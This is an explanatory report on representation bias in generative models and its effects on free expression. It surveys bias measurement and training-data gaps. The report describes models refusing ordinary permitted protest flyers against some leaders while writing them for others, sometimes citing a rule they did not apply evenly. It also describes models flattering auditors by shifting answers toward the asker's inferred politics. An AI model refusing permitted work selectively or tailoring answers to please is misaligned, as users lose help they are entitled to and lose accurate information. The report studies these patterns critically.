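# Representation bias in generative models, and what it means for free expression and access to information

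## What representation bias is and why it bears on free expression

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other material on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, as do many search engines, writing aids and customer-service tools. A model has representation bias when the way it treats or portrays viewpoints, dialects or communities systematically departs from a stated standard, such as their share of the population, the facts, or equal treatment. This bears on free expression because people use these models to write and to find information.

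The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides a plain example. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten language models for protest flyers against various leaders, using the same wording each time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused every request for a flyer against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles, but refused four of five against the Thai king and three of five against Xi. The requests came from an address in Australia, where Thai and Chinese speech laws have no force.

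Some refusals cited a policy against criticising any political leader, which evidently did not apply to Trump. But a model's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the cause, and the Board could not determine the cause from the answers alone. The cause might be the documents the model learned from, later training, a deliberate restriction, or several of these.

### How a model is built and where bias gets in

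Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, after filtering out what they consider junk or abuse. Communities that publish little online supply little of this text, while governments that control their press can supply a great deal. The Associated Press noted in *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) that this exposes even US-built models to foreign controls when they learn from non-English text. Filtering adds further distortion, since a filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse removes the writing of people who use it.

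The next step is pretraining. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely. After billions of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which continues text in the style of its training documents and reproduces their errors and proportions. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that even an accurate sample contains few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the model will probably serve that group less well.

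Everything after that is post-training, in which developers train the base model further on smaller, hand-picked sets of examples. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Developers often use these judgments to train a separate reward model, which scores answers to guide the main model. The main model learns the judges' views of what counts as helpful or harmful. Models also learn most of their refusals in post-training, whether they decline a task openly or dodge it. Outsiders can see very little of this. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed eight leading providers for its report *That Violates My Policies* and found that none disclosed its training data in a meaningful way. Developers also rarely publish the criteria their raters apply.

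People seldom use a trained model on its own. The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before the user's message. These instructions can change the output in ways the user cannot detect. *Position is Power* (2025) compared six commercial models and found more bias in their descriptions of demographic groups when information about the group appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message. An output filter may also block an answer after the model has generated it.

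For the flyers, the Board used a bland system prompt and switched off the optional filters of the cloud services that hosted the models. The bias is therefore more likely to have come from the documents and the training than from anything added afterwards. Bias from those sources is also harder to escape, because many products use the same model. A bank or software firm that builds on the model can write its own system prompt, but may struggle to override a restriction that the developer trained in.

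### Three forms

The word "systematic" in the definition matters because one strange answer is not a bias. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that no single story can get an invented chief executive's gender wrong, since the character has no true gender, but that many stories together can still leave some people out.

A model can amplify a group or view, making it appear more often than the standard warrants. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the pictures it was trained on, and at first found that the generator considerably exaggerated gender imbalances.

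A model can suppress a group or view by making it appear less than it should. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions written by Americans on ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, which is a problem if they are meant to inform officials about what the public thinks.

A model can also misrepresent a group or view by showing it in a false or oversimplified form. Google's Gemini, for example, once produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats this case as a sign of a wider problem.

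Machine-learning researchers have often used the term more narrowly, for a fault in the data. Suresh and Guttag define representation bias as occurring when the training data contain too few examples of some part of the population that will use the system. Their example is ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also applies the term to data that do not represent the world's population. The wider sense is more useful for generative models, because a model may refuse to write a flyer for reasons unrelated to missing data.

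### Four standards that conflict

Measuring representation bias requires a standard for comparison. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why, even though calling a behaviour biased is already a judgement. Most findings of representation bias in generative models use one of four standards.

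Under the population-share standard, the output should mirror some real population. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) formalizes this as "matching generative odds". If P(a) is group a's share of the target population and Q(a) is its share of the model's output, the rule requires Q(a) = P(a) for every group. A rival rule, "equalized generative odds", requires Q(a) to be the same for all groups, whatever their size in the world.

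Share of the source text is a suitable benchmark for summaries, where the model works from documents it is given. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) scored news summaries this way and also by equal exposure for left, centre and right. A summary can do well on one score and badly on the other. If six of ten articles come from the left, three from the centre and one from the right, a summary that divides its sentences 60/30/10 matches the mix of sources exactly but leaves a gap of 50 percentage points between left and right. A summary in equal thirds closes that gap but gives the right more than three times its share of the sources. Neither score measures whether the ten articles were a fair selection.

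Factual accuracy is a test of whether the output is true, and the Nazi pictures clearly fail it. To be accurate, a model must also treat groups differently where the world does. For example, US law on compulsory military service applies to men and not to women, so an answer that treats them the same is wrong. Factual accuracy cannot settle a dispute about values or determine how many of the characters in invented stories should be women.

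The flyer test is based on the standard that a model should treat matched requests equally. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature, such as the country, the party or the dialect, and attribute any difference in the answers to that feature. This method dominates the field. Wang and colleagues examined 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model treats every group alike. A model could therefore do well on most of them while getting the law on conscription wrong. It is less clear why models make such errors. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Ten models did better on four benchmarks when the researchers had them identify the differences before deciding. The improvement fits the proposal, though working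 in steps might help for other reasons.

Equal treatment also depends on which requests count as alike. Someone defending Claude's refusals could argue that these two requests were not, because a person can be imprisoned for a flyer against the Thai king but not for one against the British king. Several of the refusals did mention danger. However, the request came from Australia and gave no sign that anyone would hand out the flyer in Thailand, which weakens this defence. More test runs would not settle the question, because the disagreement is about which requests should be treated as alike.

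### One output, several verdicts

Zheng and colleagues asked six leading models, 30 times each, to create a character who was a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of chief executive posts and make up 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between categories would be 50%. The models overrepresented women relative to all three figures, though by very different amounts.

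Suppose women make up 33% of the people in an occupation and about half of the country's population. If a model produced 33 women in every 100 characters with that job, it would match the workforce but fall about 17 points short of the population, and a critic could fairly say that it suppressed women. If it produced 50, it would match the population but overrepresent women relative to the workforce.

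Zheng and colleagues argue for using the resident population as the benchmark, at least when the user hasn't asked for anything more specific. They object to using workforce figures because these reflect past barriers and discrimination, and because a statistic's accuracy does not make it a rule for fiction. They accept workforce figures where realism is the aim, as in a simulation of a workforce. They also object to giving each category an equal share, because splitting one category in two would give its members a larger total share even though the population hadn't changed. Not everyone will accept their premise that a story set in a country should take account of everyone who lives there, and they describe their choice as open to challenge.

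The choice of target has large effects on the scores. The same researchers measured how far the race, religion and sexual orientation of 51,840 generated characters differed from those of the resident population, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The six models' average scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. When the researchers changed only the target, from the resident population to equal shares for each category, individual scores moved by about 0.3 on average. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the results switched between acceptable and unacceptable, depending on how large a gap was tolerated.

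A careless comparison can mislead as badly as a contested one. Seshadri and colleagues re-examined the occupations for which a model had appeared to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data. The training captions often named a person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. Once they accounted for such differences, most of the amplification disappeared. In response to disputes of this kind, *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) recommends stating the target first and then reporting how closely the output meets it. This lets readers who prefer another target redo the calculation, though it doesn't show that the original target is right.

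### Harm in the portrayal, harm in what people get

Researchers distinguish between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, from a social group. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. Suresh and Guttag use the example of a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records beside African American names. The search engine causes representational harm by spreading a stereotype, even if no lender sees the advertisements. If a lender does see them and turns an applicant down as a result, the harm is also allocative.

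Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish a system's behaviour (stereotyping, demeaning and erasure) from its harmful effect, which is to further entrench an unjust ranking of groups. Measuring the behaviour therefore does not measure the harm. Blodgett and colleagues found researchers confusing the two. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

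Most bias in stories and pictures is representational. Refusing to write a political flyer is closer to allocative bias, because one user receives the flyer and another, who asked in the same words, does not.

### Whose expression is at stake

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". This makes access to information part of freedom of expression, so a model can affect that freedom without stopping anyone from speaking.

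People who use generative models to write want help saying what they mean in their own voice. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 report by the writers' organisation PEN America, credits generative AI with lowering barriers to expression, including for people with disabilities, but warns that it also makes disinformation and online abuse easier to produce. People who use the models to find information want accurate answers and a fair range of views, and want to know when a model has left something out. The communities that models portray may not use them at all. OpenGlobalRights' *Unequal inputs, unequal outcomes* describes how AI systems misunderstand, misrepresent or ignore material in languages such as Persian, whose speakers have little say in how they are portrayed to others. Developers want to decide what kind of product to offer, and worry about misuse, regulators and their reputation.

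These interests conflict in ordinary use. One-sided text suits a campaigner who asks for a one-sided leaflet, but not a student who asks what the dispute is about. A comedian's joke may demean the community it portrays. A refusal that protects one party can therefore disadvantage another, and no single setting for "balance" will suit them all.

The law does not apply to all four parties in the same way. Human rights treaties and the First Amendment to the US Constitution directly bind governments but not companies. Anthropic breaks no treaty when Claude declines to write a flyer, but a state that ordered the refusal might. Companies do have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but those principles are not legally binding. The distinction between governments and companies matters most when a government tries to correct a model's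 bias. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board's findings alongside a proposal that the US Federal Trade Commission put out for comment in the same month, aimed at "ideologically motivated distortions" in models' answers. A federal rule against a company's slant is an act of government and therefore subject to the First Amendment, which treats the slant itself as a private choice.

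## How the bias is measured

Researchers measure representation bias in language models in four main ways. They compare a model's answers with opinion polls, send it paired prompts, count its refusals, or repeat a request many times and measure how much the answers vary. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that refused every political question would treat both parties equally but represent nobody's opinions.

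### Opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 multiple-choice poll questions into a test called OpinionQA, and most later comparisons with polls follow their method. The questions came from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Because Pew records each respondent's answers and demographic details, the researchers could work out how opinion divided on each question, both among the whole public and within each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

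The researchers put multiple-choice survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could read off the probability of each letter instead of asking the same question repeatedly. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, so that they could compare each model's spread of answers with the public's.

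For the comparison they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one spread into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps along the scale it travels. Simpler measures treat all wrong answers alike. If everyone in the country chose "a great deal", those measures would rate a model that chose "a fair amount" no better than one that chose "not at all". With N options the distance (WD) is at most N − 1, so the score is:

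score = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% between them, while the model puts 90% on the first and 10% on the second. For ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The public's running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The gaps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.9 and the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7. The first option is the most common answer for both, but the score is below 1 because the model's answers are far more concentrated on it.

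Santurkar and colleagues used "representativeness" to mean how closely a model matched the general public. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any of the nine models was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All nine were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

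Some models trained on human feedback resembled different groups from base models. OpenAI's base model davinci matched conservatives and liberals about equally, scoring 0.773 and 0.774. Text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well, and its score fell further for conservatives (to 0.683) than for liberals (to 0.721). One reason it matched liberals less well is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with each other. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models.

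The researchers also tested steerability, whether a model can take on a group's opinions when prompted to. They used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, and kept whichever of three prompt phrasings worked best. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of topics on which the group a model matched best was also its best match overall. Scores ranged from 0.388 to 0.622. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal on most topics, were closest to conservatives on religion.

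Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and advise developers against training models to score well on it. A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the United States. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. It uses a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. The one Anthropic model tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closest to Russian opinion, but asking how a Russian would answer did, partly through stereotypes.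 With that prompt, the model assigned a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians chose.

### What a good match can hide

A model can score well on a poll test by guessing. In the worked example, a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.83, beating the model that picked the public's favourite. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this problem in practice in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, and the answers depended heavily on the order and lettering of the options, with a tendency towards "A". Once they averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were close to random. A model that answers this way will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever text it learned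 from. The pattern persisted after post-training, though answers then varied more from question to question. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the options were reordered, but that doesn't answer this objection, because the answers look random after reordering.

A model can also match a population's answers to each question separately and still resemble no real population. Suppose half of a country wants higher taxes, half wants stricter immigration rules, and these are mostly different people. A model that simulated people who held the two views independently would get both totals right but miss the division between the two camps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. It compared telling a small model to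 answer like a group with using versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from that group.

The Reddit versions came closer to the human answers on single questions. Williams and colleagues also worked out which answers tend to go together across the groups, and correlated the models' pattern with the human one. The correlation was 0.09 for the Reddit versions and 0.16 for the instructed model, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. The test involved a single small model and used group averages, so it doesn't measure how large the problem is in leading models. It does show that a model can match people better on single questions but worse on which answers go together.

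Technical settings that many studies don't report can change the result as well. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put questions from the same survey to four small models. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and many answers were sampled, it differed from US opinion by 0.022 on a squared scale, about as much as one Western country differs from another. When the model always produced its most probable wording, the difference was 0.188, more than the difference between the United States and Iran. But in the setting with the close match, the model's answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's are.

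The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 poll questions that divide the US parties. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

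Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time and nearly always described the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, but the swing in the models' answers exists whatever the explanation. A score from a test with no stated asker is therefore a poor guide to the answers a conservative user will get.

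### Forced choices and open answers

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this format affects measurements of bias, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. Without such prompts, four of the ten models in the new study never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides and six refused to answer. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model look partisan on questions where it would otherwise have given both sides.

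Rewording the same request could move GPT-3.5 further across the political compass than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions, although the model always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. When Röttger and colleagues asked for opinion pieces, such as blog posts, instead of multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model on 23. Every switch was from agreeing to disagreeing, so the format probably affected how readily the models agreed with anything. In the open answers too, GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 propositions under one phrasing and disagreed with them under another. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on realistic tasks and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

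*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends Political Compass studies, arguing that a fixed format makes large comparisons manageable and citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. That is a fair reason to use questionnaires to find which way a model leans, but it doesn't make them reliable for measuring how far.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test, *IssueBench*. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages in real chatbot conversations. They combined each template with neutral, positive and negative versions of each issue, which made 2.49 million prompts. They ran 636,000 of these on eight models and had another model rate each response on a five-point scale from wholly for to wholly against the issue.

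When prompts were worded neutrally, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. That stance was often neutral, but GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently for or against on 111 of the 212 issues. The test also detects resistance to instructions. On 86 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually added some points in favour when the prompt called for a negative text.

Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a lean found with multiple-choice questions would also appear in ordinary writing. *IssueBench* compared models with voters on 20 issues, and on 17 of them all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The direction of the lean therefore seems to carry over to writing, at least for these models. However, the voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not be typical of US politics.

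### Paired prompts

The flyer test uses paired prompts, a method that doesn't require a poll. Researchers send each prompt in a pair several times, score the answers, and subtract one prompt's average score from the other's. The score might be the share of requests the model fulfilled, or a grade for quality or tone. Matched-guise tests use this method to compare dialects, and developers use it in their own political evaluations.

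A test needs enough repetitions to distinguish bias from chance. When asked for five flyers about each leader, Claude refused all five about Xi Jinping and none about Donald Trump. If the choice of leader made no difference, five refusals among ten requests would all involve the same leader only about once in 126 times. Gemini refused three of the flyers about Xi and none about Trump. Three refusals would all involve the same leader about once in six times by chance, so Gemini's result alone is weak evidence of bias.

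A single score can miss some kinds of unequal treatment. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how 11 models handled requests for and against the same position in several languages. It graded each pair for even-handedness and separately measured the gaps in refusals and hedging. The hedging gap can reveal a model that answers both requests but fills one answer with reservations. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used pairs about international conflicts, scored the inconsistency on five dimensions, and recorded which country the inconsistency favoured.

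A gap between the two answers does not show which one is wrong, because the model may have given one side too much help or the other too little. The answers can also be inaccurate when there is no gap, as the conscription example showed.

### Counting refusals

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, usually broken down by topic, country or language. Deciding what counts as a refusal is the hard part. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of answers about political figures, distinguishes error messages, stock phrases and refusals that the model composes itself. The study counted some answers as refusals only because the model wrote that it did not know the person. A high refusal rate for a country's politicians may therefore reflect a lack of training data about them or extra caution about certain figures, and it is often impossible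 to tell which from the wording of the answers.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish censorship from safety refusals. The researchers remove the political content from a request and send it again. If the model refuses less often, they infer that it was reacting to the politics. This inference is sound only if the new request is as dangerous as the old one. For example, someone who asks for help with a banned march may face arrest. Without the politics, the request is for help with a long walk, and the model may refuse less often because that is safer.

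Refusal rates also miss partial refusals, in which a model answers some of the question and avoids the rest. The rates depend on the answer format as well. In OpinionQA, some feedback-trained models chose the option to refuse as little as 1–2% of the time. In the Political Compass study, where models could answer more freely, 95 of the 100 invalid answers stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

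### How much the answers vary

Diversity tests check whether a model keeps giving the same answer when many would be acceptable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, from near 0 for unrelated texts to near 1 for almost identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

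Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers mean little without a proper baseline. The original study compared them only with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, and 20–32% of those also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found much repetition when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, as 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would be more varied.

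Researchers can avoid the problem of similarity scores by counting distinct ideas. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, split models' answers into separate factual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If p is each group's share of all the claims, their measure of diversity is:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

This measure expresses variety as a number of equally common claims. In the poll example above, the public's 40/30/20/10 split is as varied as 3.6 equally common answers, and the model's 90/10 split is as varied as 1.4. Wright and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics, and all of them produced less varied claims than the top results of a Google search. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Letting a model draw on search results increased the variety, but more for some countries than for others.

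Other studies have found similar narrowness. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) considered only valid answers and found that leading models often kept to a few standard ones when many were available. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found repetitive answers across 13 languages. How repetitive they were depended much more on how well the model handled the language than on features of the language itself, such as grammar.

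A model could add variety by inventing views that nobody holds, so more variety does not always mean better representation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold five views and the model lists four, three of which are among those five, coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. Someone still has to list the views people hold, and a view they leave off can disappear from the model's answers without lowering its coverage.

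### Language models as judges

Large studies produce more answers than people can read, so researchers often have a language model grade them. These LLM judges have biases of their own. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that an answer's position, its length and the model family that produced it can affect the verdict, and proposes a statistical correction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

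In political tests, the judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different points on the political spectrum and checked them with a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced answer. The judges did not place the balanced answer in the centre. Their scores agreed closely, but that does not rule out a bias shared by all three.

Comparing the judge's grades with human ones is a better check. Two of the *IssueBench* researchers labelled 500 texts by hand and found that their judge often confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. *Poli-Bias* did not use its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade other Anthropic models. It also repeated the grading with a second judge, hid the countries' names, and compared the grades with human ones, and its main conclusions held. *Clash of Languages* checked whether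 judges favoured their own models' answers, and found a difference of less than half a percentage point for its Gemini judge.

Human graders are less useful when they disagree with each other. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each example and found that LLM judges were less accurate on answers that divided the raters. Contested political questions are likely to produce many such answers.

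### Old results and new models

Developers replace their models so quickly that many results are out of date soon after publication. The eight models in *IssueBench* were state of the art in November 2024, but none is a leading model now. The models in OpinionQA are even older. Researchers would have to repeat these tests on current models to find out whether the results still hold.

In 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel used the poll method to compare six newer models' answers to 1,540 Pew questions with those of Democrats and Republicans, measuring the differences by Wasserstein distance. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions. The diversity of models' output has been less stable. Wright and colleagues found that it rose substantially between the models of late 2022 and those of 2025 in most of the model families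 they tested, so older studies may overstate how repetitive current models are.

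## Training data: who is in it and who is filtered out

Some of the bias these tests detect comes from a model's training text, much of which starts as public web pages. Before a page reaches a training set, a crawler has to find it and have permission to copy it. The developer's software then identifies the page's language, checks it against lists of banned words and websites, scores its quality and discards duplicates. Communities can lose text at any of these steps. Commercial developers disclose little, so most of the evidence comes from open corpora (text collections anyone can inspect) and from filters that researchers have rebuilt from published descriptions.

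### Who writes online

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and publishes them. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that 40.6% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026.

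These shares have little to do with how many people speak each language. The table's figures come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, and describe an earlier 2026 crawl. The last column converts each share into pages per 1,000 speakers, assuming a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, the size of Common Crawl's February 2026 release.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
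|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 570 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 930 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 95 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 175 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 115 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 37 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 12 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 1,400 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of Common Crawl, although Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because Common Crawl's language detector probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. People also don't always write online in the language they speak at home. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. The shares still matter to users, because the quality of models' translations correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm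 of a language's share.

Where few people publish in a language, a handful of institutions can supply much of the text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state-funded media, mostly independent broadcasters, account for 7.0% of the Hausa pages in FineWeb-2, a recent multilingual corpus, but 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Having a lot of text doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that Persian has plenty of raw text, including one corpus of 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but little preference data and little labelled text in varieties other than standard Iranian Persian.

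English text is also unevenly spread across countries. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers behind 175,000 pages in C4, a corpus that Google built from an April 2019 crawl. Just over half were in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to where text comes from, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server abroad.

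### What crawlers reach and who blocks them

Crawlers find pages by following links, so they can easily miss a community site that few others link to. For some of its older crawls, Common Crawl started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and went at most six links deep. It added other starting points, including pages in 130 less-represented languages. Since October 2024, it has also asked volunteers for addresses in languages other than English. Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan reports that 67 people have helped add more than 4,700 addresses. Each can lead to many pages, but the total is small compared with the 45.5 million hosts in the February 2026 crawl.

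Website owners can keep crawlers out, usually with a robots.txt file that lists what automated visitors may copy. Common Crawl's crawler obeys these files and avoids overloading servers, so its archive tends to underrepresent highly ranked sites, according to its statistics page on Hugging Face. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that more owners are withdrawing permission to use their data, especially owners of high-quality and heavily used sources.

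If one English newspaper blocks crawlers, hundreds of others still cover the same events, but a small language may have no other newspaper to fill the gap. *Infini-News* (2026) describes 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news crawl. English, Spanish and Russian each supplied millions of articles a month, while five small languages supplied between ten thousand and a million times fewer. In some months the crawl found only one eligible publisher in such a language, and in others none. One publisher's decision to block could therefore remove all of a language's news from the crawl. Owners may still have good reasons to block, since some creators do not want developers to train models on their work, as Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) note in *AboutMe*.

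### Language identification

Developers next sort the pages by language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) discarded about half of its documents at this step because they were not in English.

Language-detection software makes more mistakes with small languages and non-standard writing. Common Crawl's detector recognises 160 languages, so it cannot correctly label a page in any other. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues explain that detectors for many small languages are trained mainly on religious text, such as Bible translations, and perform poorly on ordinary web pages. Developers therefore collect little web text in those languages, which leaves them little material for training a better detector.

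More than 80 volunteers labelled web text in 109 language varieties for *CommonLID*. The researchers compared eight language detectors on this text and five older test sets, and none did well on every kind of text. The older tests had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. The new test may also overestimate accuracy, because the researchers used existing detectors to find text for the volunteers to label.

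Filters also remove English text by people outside the main English-speaking countries. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which often reveals who runs the site and where, then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. When they removed the pages that Common Crawl's language detector rated least English, sites linked to East Asia lost pages at 2.4 times the rate of sites linked to Northern Europe. Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some of the pages mixed languages or included translations. On others, the detector misclassified the names of people, places and products as another language.

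### Word blocklists and the C4 audit

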